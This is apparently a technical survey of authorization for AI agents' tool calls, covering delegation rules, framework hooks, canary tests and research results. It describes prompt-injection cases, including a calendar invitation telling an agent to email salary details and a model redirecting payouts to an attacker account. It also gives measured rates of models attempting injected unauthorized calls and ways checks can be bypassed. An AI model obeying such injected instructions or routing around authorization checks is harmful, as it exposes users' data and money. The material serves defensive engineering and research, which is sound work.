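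### Rules for tools and agents that arrive later

Registering a tool should make it available to the runtime without giving anyone permission to use it:

```python
def register(source, name, function):
    tool = ToolId(source, name)
    if ALIASES.setdefault(f"{source}__{name}", tool) != tool:
        raise ValueError("two tools would share one name")
    FUNCTIONS[tool] = function
```

This function never writes to the policy, so `dispatch` denies a new tool until the operator allows it, unless the relevant grants are `Grant.ALL`. A server that reconnects can register its tools again without error. The duplicate check is needed because a tool `c` from source `a__b` and a tool `b__c` from source `a` would both become `a__b__c`. The runtime must supply the source label, since a plugin that could choose its own might register as `builtin`.

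Late registration is a legitimate feature. LangChain's *feat: dynamic tool registration via middleware* relaxed a rule in the agent framework so that developers can add and run tools that were not registered when they created the agent. Adding a service to Amazon's AgentCore Gateway immediately makes it available to every agent that can reach the gateway, and AWS tells operators to add a separate default-deny policy. Under default deny, someone has to review each new tool, and users may wait for a feature that is already installed.

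A sub-agent may use only the tools that it, its parent agent and the user are all permitted to use. If a user called Mia asks `helper` to tidy up old tickets, and `helper` hands the task to a sub-agent called `archivist`, then `archivist` may use a tool only if Mia and `helper` are permitted to use it too.

| Tool | Mia | `helper` | `archivist` | Call by `archivist` for Mia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
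| `search_tickets` | allowed | allowed | allowed | runs |
| `delete_ticket` | allowed | not allowed | allowed | denied |
| `read_file` | allowed | allowed | not allowed | denied |
| `export_logs` | not allowed | allowed | allowed | denied |

If U, P and C are the sets of tools allowed to the user, parent and child, the child may use U ∩ P ∩ C. Each further handoff adds another set to the intersection, which can only remove tools. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves more generally, by induction, that if every step in a delegation chain can only narrow the authority it received, and a check verifies each step, no agent in the chain can exceed the original grant. The paper cites a technical report on a system called cA2A, which checks such chains in about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff, so these checks should add little delay.

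In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a sub-agent's grant must stay within its parent's purpose, data labels and permitted destinations, as well as its permitted tools. For example, an agent that may send a contract summary to the user and to internal recipients can create a formatting sub-agent that may send it only to the user. If the parent tries to add an outside web address, the system rejects the grant before the sub-agent starts. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also applies the rule to budgets, so sub-agents running at once can't together exceed their parent's remaining budget.

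`Caller` stores the agents' names, not a copy of their permissions. If the operator removes a tool from `helper` while `archivist` is working, `archivist`'s next call to that tool also fails. Copying the intersection of their permissions at the handoff would be faster but would leave the old permissions in effect. Storing names also helps with sub-agents that keep running after someone has shut down their parent, a problem that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes. Deleting the parent's entry from the policy blocks all the sub-agents' tool calls, although someone still has to stop the processes.

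The intersection rule stops a main agent that can't send email from delegating email. This is a drawback for operators who deliberately give the main agent few tools and let specialists do the risky work, as AstrBot's design allows. Giving the main agent the email tool so it can delegate would defeat the purpose. The operator can better handle this exception explicitly, by giving each agent a second list of tools it may pass on but not use. `allowed` would then check this list for every agent in the chain except the last. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* offers another way to make the exception explicit, in which a sub-agent that needs broader authority gets a new grant from an independent authority.

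### Keeping the policy out of reach

Neither the model nor a plugin should be able to change the policy. OpenClaw's agents could once rewrite sensitive gateway settings, and PraisonAI's approval list accepted changes without a password. An agent with a file tool or a shell could still edit the policy file after its settings tool is blocked, so the file should belong to a different operating-system account from the one that runs the agent. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes a monitor in which the runtime fixes each tool's destination and permitted arguments at registration, and a destination or policy label that the model makes up can't alter the decision.

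Plugins are harder to contain. In Python, any code in the same process can replace `allowed` with a function that always returns true. The frozen sets in the example prevent accidents, such as two agents sharing a changeable list, but they don't stop a hostile plugin. An operator who doesn't trust the plugins has to run them, or the check, in a separate process. That slows the program somewhat and makes it harder to deploy, so it may not be worth doing for plugins the operator has reviewed.

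When a person must approve a call, the approval should cover only that exact agent, tool and set of arguments, and the runtime should use it up before the tool runs, as in *Agenra* (2026).

The policy file should have explicit words for no tools and all tools:

```yaml
agents:
  helper: [builtin/read_file, builtin/search_docs]
  greeter: none
  lab_assistant: all
```

In YAML, `none` is ordinary text, but a blank value becomes Python's `None`. The program that loads the file should reject blanks so that the operator finds the mistake at start-up. If a blank gets through, `covers` treats it as no permission. The value `all` also permits tools registered later, which cancels the rule that new tools start as denied. It suits a test installation better than an agent that strangers can message.

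### In the runtime, the tool or a gateway

The check can also go in the tool's handler, the function that runs when the tool is called, or in a gateway between the runtime and its MCP servers.

| Place | Information available | Calls it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch in the runtime | user, chain of agents, tool, arguments | tools that the model's provider runs, tools inside another agent program, requests that a shell sends directly to a server |
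| Tool's handler | arguments, and the file or record the tool is about to change | calls to any tool whose author left out the check |
| Gateway before MCP servers | tool name, arguments, credentials sent with the request | built-in tools, plugins, and MCP servers that the runtime starts locally |

Surapani and colleagues use one example to compare places where a call can be checked. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email salary details to an outside address. A check in the email tool can refuse outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this message from one the user requested. A gateway receives a valid credential and an outside address, so without information about the task it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the runtime can take into account that the user asked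 only for a summary. But if a sub-agent reaches the email service by another route, only a check at the service will stop the message.

They conclude that checks near the model have more context and checks near the resource are harder to avoid, and recommend using several layers. For a team that can build only one, the runtime is usually the best choice because it covers built-in tools and has a record of which agent made the call. A gateway is better for a team that runs many different agent programs against the same servers, because the team doesn't have to write and maintain the check in each program.

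A handler check makes sense for tools with serious effects. In *Otto Support*, the security company Bishop Fox recommends one for tools that create access tokens, change who owns an account or run system commands, even when a filter already hides those tools. Handler checks are unreliable as the only layer because a runtime with 60 tools needs 60 of them, and operators usually can't edit the handlers on someone else's server.

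A gateway can't distinguish the help-desk agent from the billing agent if all agents share one credential. A gateway that reads only the tool name in the HTTP header also relies on the server to reject a request whose body names a different tool. MCP defines a `HeaderMismatch` error for this, but a poorly implemented server may not return it. Reading the body as well is slower but safer. According to Model Context Protocol, servers can also have selected arguments copied into headers, which would let a gateway check an account number, for example.

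### What frameworks and MCP libraries provide

Most current frameworks let developers attach a per-call check, but developers have to write it themselves. Mellafe Zuvic found that neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex, another agent framework, checks an authorization policy by default between validating a call's arguments and running the tool. When a model requests a missing tool, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" result to the model but generates no security event, so operators have to add logging to detect the request.

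In LangChain, developers can put the check in `wrap_tool_call`, a hook that surrounds each tool call. As LangChain's *Custom middleware* explains, the hook receives a function that runs the tool, and it can refuse the call by not calling that function. When there are several such hooks, the first in the list surrounds all the others. The policy check should probably go last, where it receives the final version of the call and also covers each retry. If it went first, a later hook could change the call after the check. An earlier hook can still bypass a check in last place by running a tool itself, so this position is better only as long as reviewers check for hooks that do this.

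Of the three kinds of "guardrails" in OpenAI's Agents SDK, only tool guardrails suit this purpose. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and by default they run alongside the model, so a tool may already have run by the time one detects a problem. Tool guardrails run before each call to the function they are attached to and can reject it. However, OpenAI's *Guardrails* notes that they don't cover tools hosted by OpenAI or the SDK's built-in tools for using a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. These are among the most powerful tools an agent can have, so operators need to control them another way, such as by requiring approval or leaving them out. For sensitive security work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends refusing the action if the reviewer times out.

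In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, policy checks belong in a `PreToolUse` hook rather than the `canUseTool` callback. The callback never receives calls that an earlier rule or the permission mode has approved. The hook does run for those calls, and Anthropic confirms that a hook's denial holds even in `bypassPermissions` mode. Developers can limit a hook to certain tool names, but the list may be incomplete. Before version 2.1.314, for example, a hook limited to `Bash` did not run for commands started through a second tool, `Monitor`. A policy hook should therefore run for every tool and do its own matching.

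The same SDK partly follows the intersection rule for sub-agents. A sub-agent can't leave its parent's plan mode by requesting a more permissive mode, and since version 2.1.267 it can't switch itself to `bypassPermissions`. But if the main session already uses `bypassPermissions`, every sub-agent inherits it. Anthropic warns that sub-agents then have full access and may behave less predictably than the main agent.

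On the server side, FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers, comes closest to the procedure described here. Its checks hide a tool from the list and block calls to it, and any unexpected error in a check counts as a denial. The main gap is that, according to FastMCP's *Authorization*, the library skips all these checks in STDIO mode, where a program starts the server locally and exchanges text with it directly. A developer could find that the checks work over HTTP and then ship the server in a desktop program that uses STDIO, where none of them run. One of the built-in checks also applies only to tools with a certain tag, so forgetting the tag on a new tool leaves it open to every logged-in user.

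The documentation for OpenFGA, a separate authorization service, describes the same pair of checks for MCP servers. The server queries OpenFGA for the tools a user may call when it builds the tool list, and queries it again when the user calls one. The Go library mcp-go can filter tools for each session, according to Bishop Fox, but developers still have to write the role checks in the handlers.

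Products also need a rule for combining several policies. In Docker's agent software, a denial in either the user's global settings or the agent's own file blocks the tool, and Docker states that an allow rule in the other file can't override it. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that can allow each call, ask a person or deny it. It can apply certain fixed denials before the ordinary rules, so a broad allow rule can't cancel them. Both designs are stricter than the code above, which can forbid a tool to everyone only by leaving it out of every grant.

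### Testing that the restriction holds

Testing starts with a list of every place that writes to the tool registry or to an agent's tool list. A text search finds most of them. Developers can find others by temporarily replacing the tool list with one that records which function changed it, then using the program normally. The search should also cover code that reads `FUNCTIONS`, because AstrBot's handoff and PraisonAI's lookup went wrong when they read tools from the wrong place. Only `dispatch` should take a function from `FUNCTIONS` and run it, and an automated test can fail whenever another file mentions `FUNCTIONS`.

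The next test uses a canary, a harmless tool that the policy denies and that only adds one to a counter. The test triggers an event that might restore the tool, requests the canary, and checks that the counter is still zero. At least five events need testing:

- **Sync:** the server announces a changed tool list and the runtime fetches it.
- **Reconnection:** the connection breaks, the cached list expires, and the client fetches a new one.
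- **Handoff:** the main agent passes the task to a sub-agent, which requests the canary.
- **Compaction:** the runtime shortens a long conversation and continues it.
- **Restart:** the program stops and resumes from its saved state.

A scripted stand-in should replace the model and request the canary every time, whether or not the runtime has offered it. A real model might not call the tool, and the test would then pass without exercising the policy check. Each source of tools needs its own canary, since OpenClaw's flaw restored only bundled tools. The test should run as the least privileged user.

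Some flaws appear only when events happen in a certain order, so the test should also try random sequences:

```python
import random

EVENTS = ["sync", "reconnect", "handoff", "compact", "restart"]

def check_sequence(seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    lab = Lab()       # the policy allows control and denies canary
    history = []
    for _ in range(rng.randint(1, 8)):
        history.append(rng.choice(EVENTS))
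        lab.trigger(history[-1])
        lab.request("test__control")
        lab.request("test__canary")
        assert lab.runs("canary") == 0, f"seed {seed}: canary ran after {history}"
        assert lab.runs("control") == len(history), f"seed {seed}: control blocked"
```

`Lab` starts the real runtime with the stand-in model. It has to keep its counters outside the runtime, or a restart would reset them to zero and hide a failure. Every agent and user in the test may use the second tool, `control`. It guards against a false pass, because a runtime that had crashed or denied every call would also leave the canary's counter at zero.

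A failing test might print this:

```
AssertionError: seed 41: canary ran after ['compact', 'handoff', 'compact', 'sync']
```

The seed lets a developer repeat the same sequence. Removing one event at a time then shows which ones are needed to reproduce the failure, and property-based testing libraries such as Hypothesis can do this automatically. If the canary still runs after `['handoff', 'sync']` but not after either event alone, the sync code probably gives an existing sub-agent direct references to the tools, and the sub-agent then calls them without going through `dispatch`.

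Five events produce 780 different sequences of up to four events. If each sequence takes a second, a test can try all of them in 13 minutes. There are 390,625 sequences of exactly eight events, so testing a random sample every night is more practical for longer sequences. The sample can pass even if a bad sequence exists.

Two more tests cover the policy. The first allows the canary, runs it once, withdraws the permission without restarting anything, and checks that the next call fails. The second makes the policy store unavailable and checks that neither tool runs. Developers should also deliberately break the check once, for example by making `allowed` return true, to confirm that the canary test then fails.

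### The limit of tool names

These checks enforce a policy about tool names, but some tools can do what many others do. Suppose an operator denies `write_file`, `send_email` and `delete_ticket` but allows `run_shell`. A shell command can write a file. If the machine has network access and the command can access the right passwords, it can also send the email or delete the ticket. `dispatch` would correctly allow each of these calls because the policy permits `run_shell`. Tools that run Python code, control a browser, or send arbitrary web requests or database queries raise the same problem to varying degrees.

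Inspecting shell commands gives only limited protection. Claude Code can apply a rule against writing to a folder to its own file tools and to shell commands it recognises, but Anthropic warns that a script which opens files itself can still write there. For operators who need a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what the command can reach. The effective policy for a shell is therefore the set of files, network addresses and credentials available to it. A container with one project folder, no network access and no credentials restricts an agent more than a long list of denied tools does.

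A sandbox can stop a command from wiping the disk but can't tell whether the user wanted a particular email sent, as Surapani and colleagues point out. Where possible, operators should replace a general tool with narrow ones. For example, an agent that runs a project's tests can have a `run_tests` tool that takes no arguments and runs in a container, so that a permission for that name covers one known action. Narrow tools take more work, and they may remove most of the benefit of a coding agent meant to try unforeseen commands.

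Narrow tools can still do harm in combination. An agent may need to read a confidential file and to send email, but a policy that allows both tools by name also allows it to email the file. Preventing that requires checks on argument values or on where the data came from. Harmless-looking sources can also reveal more together than separately, as when an assistant combines someone's calendar, location and contacts. Surapani and colleagues found no system in their review that limits such accumulated knowledge to what the original task needs.

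## How well per-call authorization works in tests

An attacker can still misuse a permitted tool through its arguments when dispatch checks only the tool's name. In a June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic therefore examined whether LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the payment company Stripe, check argument values by default. The audit lists the version of the public source code it covers, so anyone can check the findings.

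All three provide capability gating, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the values the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit has two coarse limits, a list of permitted actions and an API key with restricted rights. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, customer and redirect address unchanged. The audit did not cover any further checks Stripe may run on its own servers.

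Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that these defaults are vulnerabilities. A framework has no built-in information about which bank accounts belong to a shop, so it is reasonable to leave that check to the shop's developers.

### Five checks on a payout

The same paper presents ScopeGate, an open-source program that puts each tool call through five stages before the tool runs:

1. Scope: the operator's policy must list the tool.
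2. Allowed values: each restricted argument must have a value that the operator approved.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and the operator's limit.
4. Idempotency key: a tool that changes something may need a key, which is a label for one operation that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request. The key has to come from the runtime, not from the model.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows a call only if it passed every earlier stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

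In the paper's example, an agent has a tool called `update_payout_account`, which sets the account that receives a merchant's money. The only approved account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, but a scripted model output calls the tool with `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's normal dispatch ran the call and changed the account in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate blocked the same call at the second stage, so the tool never ran.

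No part of the policy may come from a model's output, and the policy must stay fixed for the whole conversation, so that an attacker can't change it partway through. The drawback is that an operator who withdraws an approved account during an incident must also end any conversations already under way.

The money ceiling applies to each call separately, so an agent could still issue many refunds just below it. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls the general problem "authorization drift", in which each call is allowed on its own but the sequence exceeds what the user authorized. Its proposed guard compares each new call with the authority carried over from earlier accepted steps.

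### Small tests without a failure

| Test of ScopeGate | Cases | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test vectors | 48 unauthorized calls | 0 allowed |
| Adaptive run of 40 iterations | 29 unauthorized attempts | 0 allowed |
| Benign calls | 10 | 0 refused |

The 48 vectors include account names with invisible characters or look-alike letters, values of the wrong type, altered tool names and odd amounts. In the adaptive run, another model, GLM-5.2, acted as the attacker. It received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal and tried again. Nine of GLM-5.2's other iterations produced malformed calls, and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed.

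The fixed vectors also exposed an error in an early version of ScopeGate. Many programming languages have a special number value, NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison of size with it is false. In simplified form, the faulty check and its repair look like this:

```python
if amount > ceiling:                  # NaN is never greater
    raise Denied("money")

if not (0 <= amount <= ceiling):      # NaN fails this test
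    raise Denied("money")
```

The first version rejected only values that tested as too large, so NaN got through. The second applies default deny to that single number, rejecting any value that doesn't test as acceptable. The result of 0 out of 48 therefore comes from testing ScopeGate on the same vectors Mellafe Zuvic had used to repair it, and attacks outside that list remain untested.

The ten benign calls are even weaker evidence about everyday use. The author chose them, so they weren't a random sample of an agent's normal work. Even if they had been, seeing no refusals in ten calls would be compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

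Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often models attempt unauthorized calls when an injected instruction looks like part of the user's task. The average rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. Two of the cheaper models attempted the call every time, and one flagship model never did.

These figures count attempts in a sandbox that blocked real effects, so they aren't rates of successful attacks. They also don't measure how often such instructions appear in what agents ordinarily read, or which models companies use. The paper infers from price that the cheaper group suits high-volume agents, and it gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Even so, a rate of 0.189 means about 19 attempts per 100 injections of this kind, which is too many for an operator who relies on the model alone.

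### Authority passed between agents

ScopeGate's tests concern a single agent. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined systems in which agents pass tasks to sub-agents. They assume that an attacker fully controls what the model writes, and consider four threats:

- An attacker manipulates an agent into misusing authority it legitimately holds (the confused deputy).
- An attacker steals an access token and uses it from somewhere else.
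- A prompt injection leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that received more authority than its task requires.

| Software | Method | Threats prevented by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | ran it with a scripted agent | none |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | inspected the code that runs tools | none |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | inspected the code that runs tools | none |
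| MCP authorization, July 2026 version | read the specification | token theft, in part |

MCP gets partial credit because its specification ties each token to one server, so a thief can't use it at another.

The three methods provide different kinds of evidence. In the LangGraph test, a fixed script replaced the model and requested a forbidden tool, which ran. This proves that such a call gets through in that version and configuration, but doesn't measure how often a real model would make one. Inspecting code can show that the classes examined contain no check, but a reader may miss a check elsewhere or count one that never takes effect. For example, GitHub's MCP gateway once read its allowlist but didn't apply it.

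A specification is even weaker evidence of how running systems behave. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. Their finding on LangGraph is the best supported of the four, because Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion by reading the source code.

The researchers built a broker of about 160 lines of Python. At each handoff, it issues a signed token that can only narrow the sub-agent's authority, and it checks that token on every tool call. The broker blocked all four threats, resisted 11 attacks on its design, and rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

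In 2,000 simulated handoffs, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one token. The sub-agent's reach through the broker didn't grow as the system grew, which is a more useful finding than the size of the gap, since the gap follows from the number of actions in the simulation. A compromised sub-agent could still misuse the actions that belong to its task.

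These tests didn't use a live model, and the broker hasn't been connected to any of the frameworks. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code for others to test.

### Checking where an argument came from

A list of approved accounts works for a merchant whose payout account rarely changes. It doesn't help when a user asks an agent to pay whoever sent the bill in a certain file, because the operator can't list that recipient in advance. Two recent systems handle this case by checking where the recipient value came from.

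The first comes from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026). Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model reads the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, then writes permissions for that task alone. For the bill, the agent might get permission to call `send_money` once, with a recipient taken from the named file. A program that uses no model then checks each call against these permissions. If the agent follows an email's instruction to pay a different account, the program refuses the call, even though the tool and the amount are right. When the agent needs something the permissions don't cover, another model call, isolated from the agent, decides whether to add it.

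In the second system, people write the policy in advance. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes rules that can require one step before another, such as checking the balance before paying, and can forbid an agent from holding two permissions together. The rules also mark which arguments need a trusted source. The agent must declare a purpose for each call, but a hijacked model can declare a false one, so the protection depends on the other checks. An approved call gets a signed token, which in the sample banking policy lasts 30 seconds and works once.

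Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks with planted injections. Of the other benchmarks, ASB includes attacks through an agent's memory, MCPTox hides instructions in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps. InjecAgent tests for harmful actions and data theft.

| System and agent model | Benchmark | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
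|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 2.0 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% | 4.3 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 1.3 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
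| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The table can't rank the two systems, because the teams used different models and different selections of attacks.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the argument checks add. Of the 609 AgentDojo attacks they examined, 524 needed a tool that the user's task did not, so a name check limited to that task's tools would have blocked them. The other 85 used only tools that the task already needed. In a separate test on ASB with the model Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time without a defence and 5.1% with ToolFence. Removing only the argument checks raised the rate to 24.0%, so they provided nearly half of the protection in that test.

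AgentLAB was the hardest benchmark for ToolFence. Its attacks plant a story across several records to make the harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model sometimes grants too broad a permission. A different failure occurred in a test of 285 unauthorized calls, where the most fine-grained version of the checks wrongly allowed five. All five came from one task in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Checking where a value came from can't catch this, because the user did supply the account.

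Some of AgentCap's remaining failures with GPT-4o came from gaps in the policy, which had not marked an argument as sensitive or a data field as untrusted. Others were attacks meant only to make the agent write something, which no check on tool calls can stop.

All these results probably make the defences look somewhat better than they are. AgentLAB's attacks were prepared in advance against a different model, so they weren't tuned to get past ToolFence. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave testing AgentCap against adaptive attackers to future work. A determined attacker would study the policy and look for an unmarked argument.

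In a run of 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence increased the average task time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, mostly because of its extra model calls. Each AgentCap check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, though this doesn't include the rest of the task, as ToolFence's times do. A policy written in advance avoids the extra model calls.

### Legitimate calls that no rule foresaw

AgentCap based its AgentDojo policies on the tool definitions and the descriptions of the user tasks, then froze them before the tests. The policies were therefore written with knowledge of the legitimate tasks. Even so, the agent completed three fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4o and seven fewer with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it completed one or two fewer out of 51. Each test ran only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. An operator who can't see users' requests in advance can expect more refusals than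 this.

One mistaken refusal can also lead to others. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after a refusal. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. By the paper's formula, a single refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes before it may make payments again. This is sensible if the agent is under attack, but if the policy failed to allow for a legitimate case, it needlessly blocks later payments too.

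Having a model write the policy saves work but doesn't solve this problem. When Li and colleagues removed the step that adds missing permissions, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the rules while the agent runs. It stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but the agent completed only 68.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap. Progent's rules often permitted only the argument values the model had anticipated.

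Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *FAVA* a much higher rate of mistaken refusals. In their system, a model turns written instructions into structured rules, and a solver (a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) decides whether to allow each call. The system blocked 98.9% of the violations but allowed only 94 of 163 legitimate cases (57.7%). On the two test sets that describe tasks in ordinary language, it allowed 3 of 72 legitimate cases. Zhang and colleagues trace the errors to the rules the model extracted, not to the solver. They also chose to block ambiguous cases, which makes mistaken refusals more likely.

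Overall accuracy can hide such refusals. A keyword filter that blocked every case in one of those two sets scored 84.4%, the same as FAVA, because most of the cases were violations. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring mistaken refusals, burden on users and delay, as well as attacks prevented.

A handwritten policy is the better choice for an agent with a dozen tools and predictable work, such as a help-desk agent, because people can review the policy before anything runs. An assistant that takes open-ended requests needs some way to extend its permissions during a task. ToolFence's results for such assistants are promising, but its failures on long attacks are a good reason to have a person approve payments and deletions.

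### Tools added after construction

The tests of ScopeGate, the delegation broker, ToolFence and AgentCap never add a tool to a running agent. MCPTox changes tool descriptions but not which tools an agent has. ScopeGate and AgentCap would probably refuse an added tool, because each denies any tool missing from its policy, and ScopeGate's test vectors include unlisted names. But the test programs send every call through the check, and AstrBot failed to do this when it gave its sub-agents tools without their permission wrappers. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore only weak evidence that a real runtime has no path around the check.

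Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, tests a tool added at run time. Each agent has a certificate containing a hash, a short code computed from its approved tools. Before granting access, the system hashes the agent's current tools and refuses if the two hashes differ. Zhou confirmed this first with an automated test of the code, then with live models in a group of five agents, where the research agent gained a tool that its certificate did not cover. The system detected this and six other staged attacks. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs (630 tool calls) and added about 10 milliseconds to runs that lasted a minute.

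This is direct evidence that a runtime can detect a widened tool set, but it comes from a single staged addition in the author's own system. A mismatch also blocks all of the agent's access, including to tools it was already allowed to use, so even a legitimate update stops the agent until someone approves a new certificate. Surapani and colleagues argue for the same kind of reapproval because a new tool extends what an agent can do without changing its code.

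Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and considers this overhead negligible. The computing overhead is negligible, but if a person has to review each change, they would do about two reviews every working day.

Zhou's check could catch flaws like those in AstrBot's persona filter and OpenClaw if it ran after the last tool was added. It would miss PraisonAI's faulty lookup, as would any comparison of tool lists.
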